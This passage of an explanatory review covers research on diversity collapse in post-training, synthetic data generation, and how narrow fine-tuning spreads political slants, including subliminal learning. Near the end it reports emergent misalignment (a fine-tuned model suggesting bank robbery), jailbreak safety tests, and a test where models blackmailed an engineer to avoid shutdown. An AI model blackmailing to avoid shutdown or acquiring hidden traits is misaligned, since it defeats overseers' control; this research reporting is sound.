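Typicality bias is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a family of open models, at each stage of training. On a scale from 0 to 100, diversity fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning on sample answers, and then to 10.8 after preference training. About 70 per cent of the loss came before preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes an earlier study by Liu in which fine-tuning instead preserved diversity and preference training reduced it.

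The training data may explain the disagreement. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. The Think version was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two generating models, and lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. The Instruct version was fine-tuned on a similar amount of data from a wider range of sources, and lost 38 per cent. Preference training then removed another 23 per cent from Instruct but only 4 per cent from Think. In the end, Think kept 38 per cent of the original diversity and Instruct 34 per cent.

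Having more sources therefore affected when the loss occurred more than how large it was. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, because Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model and Instruct's new data restored some of the diversity. Some of the loss was desirable. On one coding test, over 90 per cent of the loss disappeared when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, so the trained models had mostly lost variety in their mistakes. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers.

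The results for contested topics are harder to interpret. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity of meaning, but its answers to the same question still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's answers reflected a real range of positions or were just inconsistent. They warn that a model can lose a viewpoint and still produce varied text, or keep the viewpoint even when its texts look similar.

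Even a small part of the training data can lead a model to repeat the same story elements. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's repeated stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, found that some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and that fine-tuning could correct both too little and too much variety.

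### Asking for several answers at once

If the typicality theory is right, a prompt writer can recover some variety by changing the form of the request. The most typical response to a request for a coffee joke is one well-known joke, but a typical response to a request for five coffee jokes with their probabilities is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues call this method verbalized sampling. In creative writing, its output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from asking for one answer at a time. With the final preference-trained Tulu 3 model, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, while ordinary requests kept less than a quarter.

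Most of the gain from verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. Human judges rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the three averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the methods on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them gave GPT-4o a coverage of 92.8 per cent, and adding probabilities lowered it to 87.2 per cent. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent.

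The way synthetic data is requested can also affect the models trained on it. Zhang and colleagues used several methods to generate sets of 1,000 competition maths problems and fine-tuned three small models on each set. Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 32.8 per cent on three maths tests. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6 per cent, while training on problems requested in lists raised it to 34.3 per cent. Basic verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1 per cent, and a multi-turn version raised it to 37.5 per cent.

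This method takes a lone prompt writer almost no effort, but it can only vary the answers to the question asked. Five responses to "Explain how minimum wages reduce employment" might describe five different mechanisms, from shorter hours to automation, and all reach the same conclusion.

### Diversity and the performance of trained models

Zhu and colleagues generated data at seven levels of diversity to study its effect. For questions about long texts, they lowered diversity by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For short stories, they varied the number of seed topics. They then fine-tuned three models, ranging from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 30,000 examples at each level and tested them on real data.

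More diverse training data made all the models better at predicting the real examples, but those trained on generated data never did as well as those trained on real data, even when the generated data was more diverse. In the story task, the most diverse sets also differed most from real stories in their statistics, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. When the researchers mixed real and generated data, moderately diverse generated examples helped if there were few real ones, but highly diverse ones made performance worse. A prompt writer who adds random topics for variety could therefore end up with a dataset that poorly represents what users ask.

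Another approach is to use a base model, which has not gone through the training that narrows its answers. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Each version received three real examples of a task and generated hundreds more. For school maths problems, the average similarity between outputs was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the tuned one, even though the base model ran at a lower temperature. The base model was also more varied when it wrote emails and newsgroup posts. The exception was a set of coding questions, where it kept repeating phrases from the three examples.

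Base models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers used one only for first drafts and had an instruction-tuned model correct each draft separately. In one draft, 45 pupils needed transport in buses with 23 seats, and the base model's answer was to rent one bus and take the other 22 pupils in a van. The second model specified that there was no van and changed the answer to two buses. It kept the scenario because the researchers had instructed it to fix errors without changing the theme.

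The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 17.8 per cent with data from the tuned Llama model, 22.4 per cent with data from either the base model or GPT-4o, and 26.6 per cent with real training problems. The two-stage method reached 29.8 per cent when the tuned Llama model made the corrections and 35.8 per cent when GPT-4o did.

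This is good evidence that a base model can make up for a shortage of examples in maths, but weaker evidence that it can do so for contested subjects. The method still depends on three examples and one set of correction instructions, which one person could easily have written. The repeated coding phrases show how closely a base model can follow its examples. The instruction-tuned model might also replace an unusual opinion with a more conventional one while "correcting" it, a risk that none of the study's tasks tested.

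### One generating model or several

A prompt writer could also divide the work among several generating models. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. They set aside a tenth of it for testing and had language models write new answers to the remaining questions. A Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers in the single-source datasets. In the multi-source datasets, Llama and three other models of similar size each answered a quarter of the questions. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 8B and Llama 70B on these datasets and, for comparison, on the original human answers.

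The human answers were more varied to begin with. They scored 89.15 for lexical diversity, which is based on how rarely phrases repeat within each answer, and the synthetic answers scored 79.60. But the synthetic answers were about three times as long, which gave them more room to repeat phrases. The two sets differed much less in how much meaning varied across answers, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

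After fine-tuning, Schaffelder and Gatt used perplexity to measure how well the original Llama models could predict the fine-tuned models' answers. A very low perplexity means the answers had stayed close to Llama's usual output. They also measured how well the fine-tuned models could predict the human answers in the test set, where lower perplexity is better. The averages in the table exclude outliers, and the 70B model's figures are for fine-tuning on data from models of roughly its own size.

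| Fine-tuning data | 8B: perplexity of its answers | 8B: perplexity on human text | 70B: perplexity of its answers | 70B: perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 8.33 | 1.20 | 5.94 |
| One generating model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 1.15 | 5.86 |
| Four generating models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 1.26 | 4.42 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 4.34 | 2.41 | 3.68 |

Training on data from one model made both Llamas' answers more predictable and made the 8B model considerably worse at predicting human text. Training on data from four models had the opposite effect on both measures, though training on human answers had a much larger effect. The human-trained models had an advantage in predicting human text because the test answers came from the same dataset as their training data.

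Other measures of diversity showed less benefit. Fine-tuning on four sources instead of one reduced phrase overlap between answers in the 70B models but not in the 8B models. Differences in the diversity of meaning were not significant. The single-source data also came from the same family as the model being trained, and the 8B and 70B models in the table were trained on their own output, so a single model from another family might have done better. Schaffelder and Gatt add that mixing models also mixes their styles and safety training, so the results cannot be attributed to diversity alone.

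The effects on safety were mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful requests, some inside "jailbreak" prompts meant to bypass refusals, and another model rated the responses for harm and quality. When the data came from small models, using one source led to more harmful responses than using four. The reverse was true for the 70B model under jailbreak prompts when the data came from medium or large models. On plain harmful requests, human data increased harm the most, raising the 8B model's average harm score by 1.93 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.06 for synthetic data. However, models trained on human data often gave lower-quality responses, which may be less useful to someone trying to cause harm.

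All the generating models received the same Dolly questions and the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". In the formula for a dataset, the experiment replaced G(x | z) with an average over four models but left the prompt shares w(z) unchanged. It therefore varied only the models, and it does not show what happens when one person writes the prompts for all four. If 86, 88, 90 and 94 per cent of the four models' answers to "Explain how minimum wages reduce employment" concluded that jobs are lost, so would 89.5 per cent of the answers in the mixture. The wording might vary much more than with one model, but the dataset would keep the writer's slant.

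## How a narrow slant becomes a general outlook

A dataset that leans one way on the minimum wage will probably make the trained model lean the same way. It may also change the model's answers about prisons, climate policy and schools, even if the dataset never mentions them. The main hypothesis is that the model learns what kind of person would write the training data, and then answers unrelated questions as that person would.

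The idea comes from pretraining, where knowing who wrote a web page helps a model predict its next word. In the United States, someone who argues that minimum wages destroy jobs is more likely than average to favour lower taxes and tougher sentencing, and a model trained on a lot of human writing can learn such connections. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person might behave in other situations.

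A simple formula shows why a few mild answers might be enough. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of what different kinds of author would write, and let P(k) be the weight on author type k. After training on examples x₁ to xₙ, the weight becomes

P(k | data) ∝ P(k) · P(x₁ | k) · P(x₂ | k) · … · P(xₙ | k)

If free-market conservatives start with 5 per cent of the weight, and each answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from one of them as from anyone else, their weight rises to 12 per cent after 5 answers, 67 per cent after 20 and over 99 per cent after 50. If half the answers leaned the other way by the same factor, their weight would stay at 5 per cent. A single prompt writer could matter because one person's small leans tend to point in the same direction.

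These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation. The formula also counts each answer as new evidence, although 50 answers to one person's prompts mostly repeat the same evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar flaw, since it adds up the error on each example separately.

### Early experiments

The early experiments used openly political data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 slanted answers to political questions. Both models adopted the slant, and the more capable GPT-3.5 did so more readily. The slant also spread to other topics, so right-leaning answers about race could affect a model's position on the economy.

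In the same year, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune*, built a pipeline for giving a model a chosen ideology. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit, and had Llama 3 70B discard low-quality posts and those that didn't fit the ideology. The same model then wrote an instruction to match each post, along with one answer that agreed with the ideology and one that opposed it. In one right-leaning example, the preferred answer recommended Fox News and Breitbart as credible sources. A few prompts therefore controlled both the selection and the content of the examples, but the slant was deliberate and easy to see.

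Later experiments used less obvious material. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. They also trained a model on individually harmless biographical facts that together suggested a particular historical figure, and the model adopted that figure's persona.

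A narrow slant doesn't always spread predictably. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry trained one model to support coastal American sports teams and another to support southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Training changed the models' political answers, but Terry found no clear reason for the particular changes.

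### Economics, music and food safety

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) report the most detailed test of this effect on ordinary-looking data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They call the effect ideological generalisation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small datasets, most with 50 to 200 answers, and then asked it about subjects the data did not cover.

The main datasets start from 200 technical questions about economics. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in a single response. The instructions described schools of economic thought, required dry academic prose and banned mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. For example, on the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption at low rates, the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced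 answer discusses trade-offs. The models fine-tuned on these answers are called Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced.

Other datasets are closer to what a company might use. One contains 62 practical questions about business and finance, and another contains about 50 answers on workplace policy that emphasise fairness and systemic causes. Music-Right and Music-Left contain answers to 100 short questions about music, which favour country music in one dataset and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. The food-safety answers come in three versions: scientific, pseudoscientific, and accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine.

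One of the researchers wrote the Music-Right, Music-Left and workplace datasets in conversation with Claude, 5 to 10 examples at a time. This makes them close to single-author synthetic data, but the study has no matching datasets written by several people, so it can't show whether having one author made a difference.

Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers also reviewed all the answers and judged them factually defensible, except for the pseudoscientific food answers, which were deliberately false. A developer could plausibly have used most of these datasets without expecting them to affect a model's politics.

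### Breadth

Graham and colleagues call the range of affected subjects *generalisation breadth*. GPT-4.1 acted as the judge and gave each answer a score from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For a test question p, the shift is

Δ(p) = s(p, fine-tuned model) − s(p, original model)

where s is the average score over repeated answers. The researchers averaged the shifts within each category of questions, and counted a category as affected if its average differed significantly from zero. The table shows four of the ten main categories, the average of all ten, and a control set of questions about hobbies and practical skills. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

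| Questions about | Econ-Right | Econ-Balanced | Econ-Left | ThinkTank-Right | ThinkTank-Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Health | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| All ten categories | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
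| Hobbies (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Econ-Right and Econ-Left moved by similar amounts in opposite directions in all ten categories, while their answers about hobbies hardly changed. The business and finance datasets had about three-quarters of the effect of the main economics datasets. The workplace dataset moved the model left by 0.15, about 90 per cent as far as Econ-Left moved in the same comparison.

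Even the balanced answers moved the model slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues interpret this to mean that balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. But the original model's average score was about 0.58, so a drop of 0.05 also brings it closer to neutral, which is 0.5. Training on answers that weigh both sides might simply have made the model more even-handed.

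The researchers used the two think-tank models to test whether the effect requires synthetic text. They collected 147 published questions and answers from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. No language model wrote or paraphrased any of the answers. Both models shifted in the expected direction, so human-written text can also cause the effect. However, the texts are openly political, and the left-leaning set covers guns and immigration as well as wages, so these models are weaker evidence that a slant spreads from one narrow subject.

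These scores are averages, so they show that the model's usual position changed but not whether its range of positions narrowed. A model could move to the right and still give varied answers.

### Amplification

Graham and colleagues' other measure, *generalisation amplification*, is the difference between the effect of fine-tuning and the effect of few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and answers in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers put five training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt, told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and repeated the test with five random selections of examples.

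amplification = Δ(fine-tuned model) − Δ(prompted model)

On new economics questions, prompting had most of the effect of fine-tuning. It moved the model 0.21 to the right, compared with 0.26 for Econ-Right, and 0.17 to the left, compared with 0.24 for Econ-Left.

The results on other subjects were much less consistent. In the main comparison, Econ-Right's shifts across the ten categories averaged −0.21, but those of its prompted counterpart averaged only −0.01. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model 0.11 to the left. For Econ-Left, the averages were +0.20 with fine-tuning and +0.15 with prompting.

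Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview which way fine-tuning will move a model. It worked well for Econ-Left but would have given almost no warning about Econ-Right. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may explain why a few left-leaning examples were enough to move it further left.

Some of the amplification could come from the larger number of examples rather than from fine-tuning itself, because the prompted model received 5 examples and the fine-tuned model received 200, four times each. In the invented calculation above, the weight on free-market conservatives rises from 12 per cent after 5 answers to over 99 per cent after 50. A prompt containing all 200 examples would make the comparison fairer.

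### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models also expressed views far more extreme than anything in their training data. Econ-Right attributed racial inequality mainly to differences in skills and preferences, and Econ-Left argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. Music-Right repeated an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

To measure this, the researchers wrote 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views and 85 about extreme left-wing ones, many of them leading questions. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

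| Model | Right-wing test | Left-wing test |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Econ-Right and Econ-Balanced both score 0.28 on the right-wing test, up from 0.09, so the slant in Econ-Right's data can't explain the whole increase. One possible cause is the scoring guide, which penalises answers that present both sides of a bigoted claim, and a model trained on balanced answers might give such answers. Fine-tuning on almost any data can also weaken a model's safety training.

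A second run of the right-wing test, with five answers per prompt instead of three, did separate the two models. On the same scale, the original model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40. Music-Right scored 0.64, almost the same as before. The slant probably made Econ-Right more extreme, but the music result is the clearest evidence of a large effect. The think-tank texts also led to some extreme answers. The share of responses scoring 0.7 or higher rose from 0.4 per cent to 24.7 per cent for ThinkTank-Right and to 5.1 per cent for ThinkTank-Left.

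### Objections to the judge and the categories

GPT-4.1 judged the answers of models derived from GPT-4.1, and language models have political leanings of their own. Graham and colleagues therefore had three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, score the same answers. The shifts in these scores correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99. Their size varied somewhat by judge, with an average for Econ-Right of −0.14 under GPT-4o and −0.21 under Claude Sonnet 5.

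The researchers also used tests that need no judge. In one, each model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original model picked the left-leaning answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for Econ-Right, 59 per cent for Econ-Balanced and 86 per cent for Econ-Left. These figures average over both answer orders. An earlier version of the test always listed the right-leaning answer first, which exaggerated Econ-Right's shift because the model tended to pick the first option.

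Results from the Political Compass Test are mixed. On its economic scale, the original model scored a left-leaning −8.4. The slanted model, Econ-Right, scored −4.0, and the balanced control, Econ-Balanced, scored −3.5, so the control moved further right than the slanted model. Music-Right moved to 3.4 on the economic scale and from −8.1 to 6.1 on the social scale, where higher scores are more authoritarian. Music-Right's agreement with the far-right AfD on a German voting-advice questionnaire rose from 24 to 89 per cent. People wrote the questions and scoring rules for both tests.

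Graham and colleagues picked the categories by hand, so the study could miss any change they didn't think to look for. An audit would need some way to find such changes. The labels for the music data also depend on a stereotype that associates country music with conservatives. Six language models classified the music answers and the multiple-choice options without seeing the labels, and their classifications matched the labels 92 per cent of the time. This shows that the stereotype is common in models' training data, but not how many people share it.

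The largest objection to applying the study's findings to single-author data is that the researchers slanted the datasets on purpose. Every answer in a set leaned the same way, whereas a prompt writer with mild opinions might produce a mix of slanted, neutral and contradictory answers. The study did not vary the share of slanted answers within a subject, so it is unclear how consistent a prompt writer would have to be to cause the effect.

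### Generic data and a second model

Developers often combine specialised data with general examples. Graham and colleagues tested the effect of doing so by adding 200 generic questions about programming, productivity and everyday tasks to the 200 economics questions. The average shift for Econ-Left shrank from +0.20 to +0.10 but remained significant in all ten categories. For Econ-Right it shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant in only two. The researchers suggest that dilution worked better on Econ-Right because its slant opposed the model's usual lean. The test mixed both kinds of data in one training run, so it doesn't show whether the outlook would survive later training on other data.

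They repeated the experiments on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, and found smaller effects. The average shift was +0.09 for Econ-Left and −0.04 for Econ-Right. Econ-Balanced moved −0.06, further right than Econ-Right, so these averages provide no evidence that the right-leaning slant spread. The multiple-choice test provides some evidence that it did, because the share of left-leaning choices fell from 39 per cent in the original Gemma to 32 per cent for Econ-Balanced and 21 per cent for Econ-Right. The share was 12 per cent for Music-Right and 54 per cent for Music-Left.

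### Evidence for an inferred person

These results show that a slant can spread, but not how. The model might represent a particular kind of person, or it might have a general left–right setting that training on any political topic can move. The spread might also come from a much shallower association between words.

The Music-Classical model is some evidence that a model infers a kind of person from its training data. Its training data sounds like a snobbish music professor, and the model gave right-leaning answers about gender identity and immigration but moved slightly left on the environment. A change along a single left–right scale would not easily produce that pattern, though the shifts were small. In workshop slides about the study, Graham and colleagues write that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, and that the mechanism is still unknown.

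Tone also seems to matter. The food-safety answers in the style of a wellness magazine were accurate, but the model trained on them was less likely to challenge users with dangerous medical delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. On a separate scale from scientific to credulous, its answers about health moved 0.48 towards the credulous end. But its answers about hobbies also moved 0.27 on that scale, so the judge was probably measuring a change in writing style as well as beliefs.

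Other results fit the shallower explanation better. The researchers asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or stir clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model chose the option associated with "right" 47 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Econ-Right and 42 per cent for Econ-Left. Conservative economic views presumably don't make people turn right more often, and the researchers suggest that this effect comes from word associations, which may also contribute to other effects.

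The best evidence that personas exist inside models comes from research on harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

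The researchers then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Increasing its activity made the original model behave badly, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls this the "toxic persona" feature and reports that it can also be used to predict whether a model will show the problem.

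The interventions show that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But villains are unusually distinctive characters, and OpenAI did not look for a feature for, say, a free-market economist. It remains unknown whether political slants spread in the same way.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found some evidence for a more general political setting. They fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics, then compared the activity of their neurons, the small computing units inside a model. About 4.35 per cent of neurons showed large differences on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65 per cent were specific to particular topics.

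To test the neurons, Zhang and colleagues copied their activity from a right-leaning model into the original model while the original wrote an answer. Copying the general neurons moved the original model to the right on every topic, while copying topic-specific ones mainly affected the matching topic. Keeping the general neurons fixed during fine-tuning reduced the slant's spread between topics by 20 per cent on average. Most of the spread remained, so these neurons can't be the whole explanation. The results also don't rule out that the model infers a person, whose opinions on many subjects might depend on the same neurons.

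### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, the training data contains some clue to the author's outlook, even if only a taste for country music. A trait can also pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues call *subliminal learning*.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers give a model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the responses that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune another copy of the same base model on these lists, without the system prompt, and that copy often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal.

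The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained models on 25,800 number lists from a model that had been told to love cats. When they adjusted all the weights, the trained model named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. When they trained only the smallest possible low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, it did so 87 per cent of the time. Developers often use such adapters because they take less computing power to train, though usually not ones this small.

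The trait can also pass through ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a model is told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Filters remove every answer that mentions the favoured subject, but models trained on the rest can still acquire the preference. Later work found that people and language models could often detect subtle traces of the preference in the answers that remained.

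Another variant doesn't generate any text. Researchers start with an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. They then calculate how much a system prompt s increases a model's preference for r⁺:

score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

A high score means the preferred answer becomes relatively more likely when the model receives the system prompt. Training on only the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the trait in that prompt, so a filter can slant a dataset even if none of the examples it keeps looks slanted.

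Cloud and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning through numbers requires the model that generates the numbers and the model trained on them to share a base model. They argue mathematically that if two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the same direction that the other's moved. If the starting weights differ, training on the same output may not have this effect.

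Newer results suggest that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used lists of numbers to pass animal preferences between small open models. They counted a training run as a success if the trained model's preference was stronger than that of every control model. In the Pythia family, 97 per cent of runs succeeded when both models were the same, and the median success raised the probability of naming the animal by 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19 per cent succeeded and the median gain was 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

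To explain this difference, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the trained model learns an internal direction with roughly the same effect as the generating model's system prompt. These directions are partly specific to each model, so they match another model's output less reliably.

Graham and colleagues had Claude write the data for GPT-4.1 partly to avoid subliminal learning. A lone prompt writer who generates data with one model and then fine-tunes a copy of the same model lacks this protection. If the system prompt asks the model to be a free-market economist, even its answers about spreadsheets might pass on some of that outlook. The number experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, so nobody knows how well their results apply to political views. Using a generating model from another family should reduce the risk.

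## Whether the outlook survives other training data

Developers rarely train a model on one person's data alone. They may mix it with general examples in the same run. When Graham and colleagues tried this, it halved the left-leaning slant and almost removed the right-leaning one. Developers may also train the model afterwards on other data, without the slanted examples.

The earlier formula for author types predicts that neutral data will not change a model's slant. A free-market conservative is about as likely as anyone else to write a given answer about spreadsheets, so training on that answer leaves the weight on each author type unchanged. In principle, the slant from 50 economics answers would remain after training on 5,000 spreadsheet answers, but 50 answers with the opposite slant would cancel it.

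In real models, neutral data can also weaken an outlook without contradicting it. A model uses the same weights for every subject, so adjusting them for spreadsheets can disturb what it learned about economics. Researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting.

### One claim in 112,000 combinations

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a language model more compassionate towards animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, generated all of the project's main documents from one template with one outlook.

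Software filled the gaps in the template at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 domains such as agriculture and healthcare, 8 document types and 7 reasoning approaches. These lists allow 112,000 combinations, so the roughly 2,500 documents could use only a small fraction of them. Every prompt included the same central claim, that researchers at Berkeley had found that empathy for animals and other non-human beings arises naturally in well-trained AI assistants. The prompt also asked for realistic statistics. In one of the resulting memos, a park in Singapore is credited with reducing the displacement of urban foxes by 65 per cent.

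The documents had wide coverage but all took the same position. In the formula for effective sample size, r for position would be close to 1, so thousands of documents would count as roughly one view. The repetition was deliberate, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted phrases such as "sentient beings" to recur in as many contexts as possible.

For comparison, they had one model write questions about randomly chosen animals and another write compassionate answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 examples of one kind or the other, then scored the models on ANIMA, their own test of 26 questions. One question is how a city could relocate a colony of foxes, and a good answer considers the harm to the foxes. Finally, they trained both models on ordinary instructions and tested them again.

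| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Score after training on documents | Score after training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but the comparison was unequal. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, while the model trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million, partly because it trained only on the answers. The result therefore doesn't show that documents work better than the same amount of question-and-answer data. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the test, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing.

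Most of the lead disappeared within 2,500 unrelated examples, even though the later training used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a quarter as high. After 5,000, the remaining half-point difference was not significant. The lead shrank partly because the question-and-answer model improved by 11 points while learning nothing in particular about animals. General skill at answering questions also raises ANIMA scores, so they don't measure compassion alone.

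Brazilek and Tidmarsh write in their list of contributions that the gains survive conventional fine-tuning, but in the abstract they write that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples. The results can support both statements if they refer to different comparisons. The advantage that disappeared was over a model that had also learned to be compassionate towards animals. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal model still scored 55.7 per cent, against 44.8 per cent for another control model, which had trained on documents about urban density made in the same way.

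Some of the outlook therefore probably survived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the urban-density documents may have had a different effect on the model's general ability to answer questions. They also tested only one small model family, and 5,000 examples is far less later training than a commercial model receives.

### Silverbook's novels

Aaron Silverbook's project began with a guess that about 70 per cent of fiction about AI shows it misbehaving. Models learn from these stories and might come to expect such behaviour of themselves. In a grant proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook estimated that doubling the supply of stories about well-behaved AI would cost about $7,000. A $5,000 grant helped pay for generating about a billion tokens of text.

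The first collection consists of 5,000 novels that reuse existing plots, such as *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion. Silverbook explains in *Meme-Magick v1* that language models were bad at ending stories and, without a plot to follow, wrote bland ones. The first 2,000 or so plots were chatbot summaries of popular public-domain fiction, and the rest came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. Each novel also had to include three randomly chosen storytelling conventions. So although one person chose the message, many earlier writers contributed to the range of stories.

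The second collection has 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, in which invented angelic beings are devoted to humanity. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and the forms include folk tales and journals. Each story illustrates three principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. The idea was to train a model on the stories and then tell it in the system prompt that it was one of these beings, so that the new stories wouldn't have to outweigh all the existing ones about bad AI.

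Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, tested this and found mildly positive results, according to Silverbook's second progress report, *Special Persona Training*. The stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. The report gives no scores and calls this comparison tentative. Neither progress report gives a separate result for the 5,000 novels.

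If the comparison is right, varied settings and plots may dilute an author's message, which a model would learn more efficiently from blunt repetition. Fiction can still have a substantial effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models at Anthropic on documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about admirable AIs. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

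### Alignment pretraining

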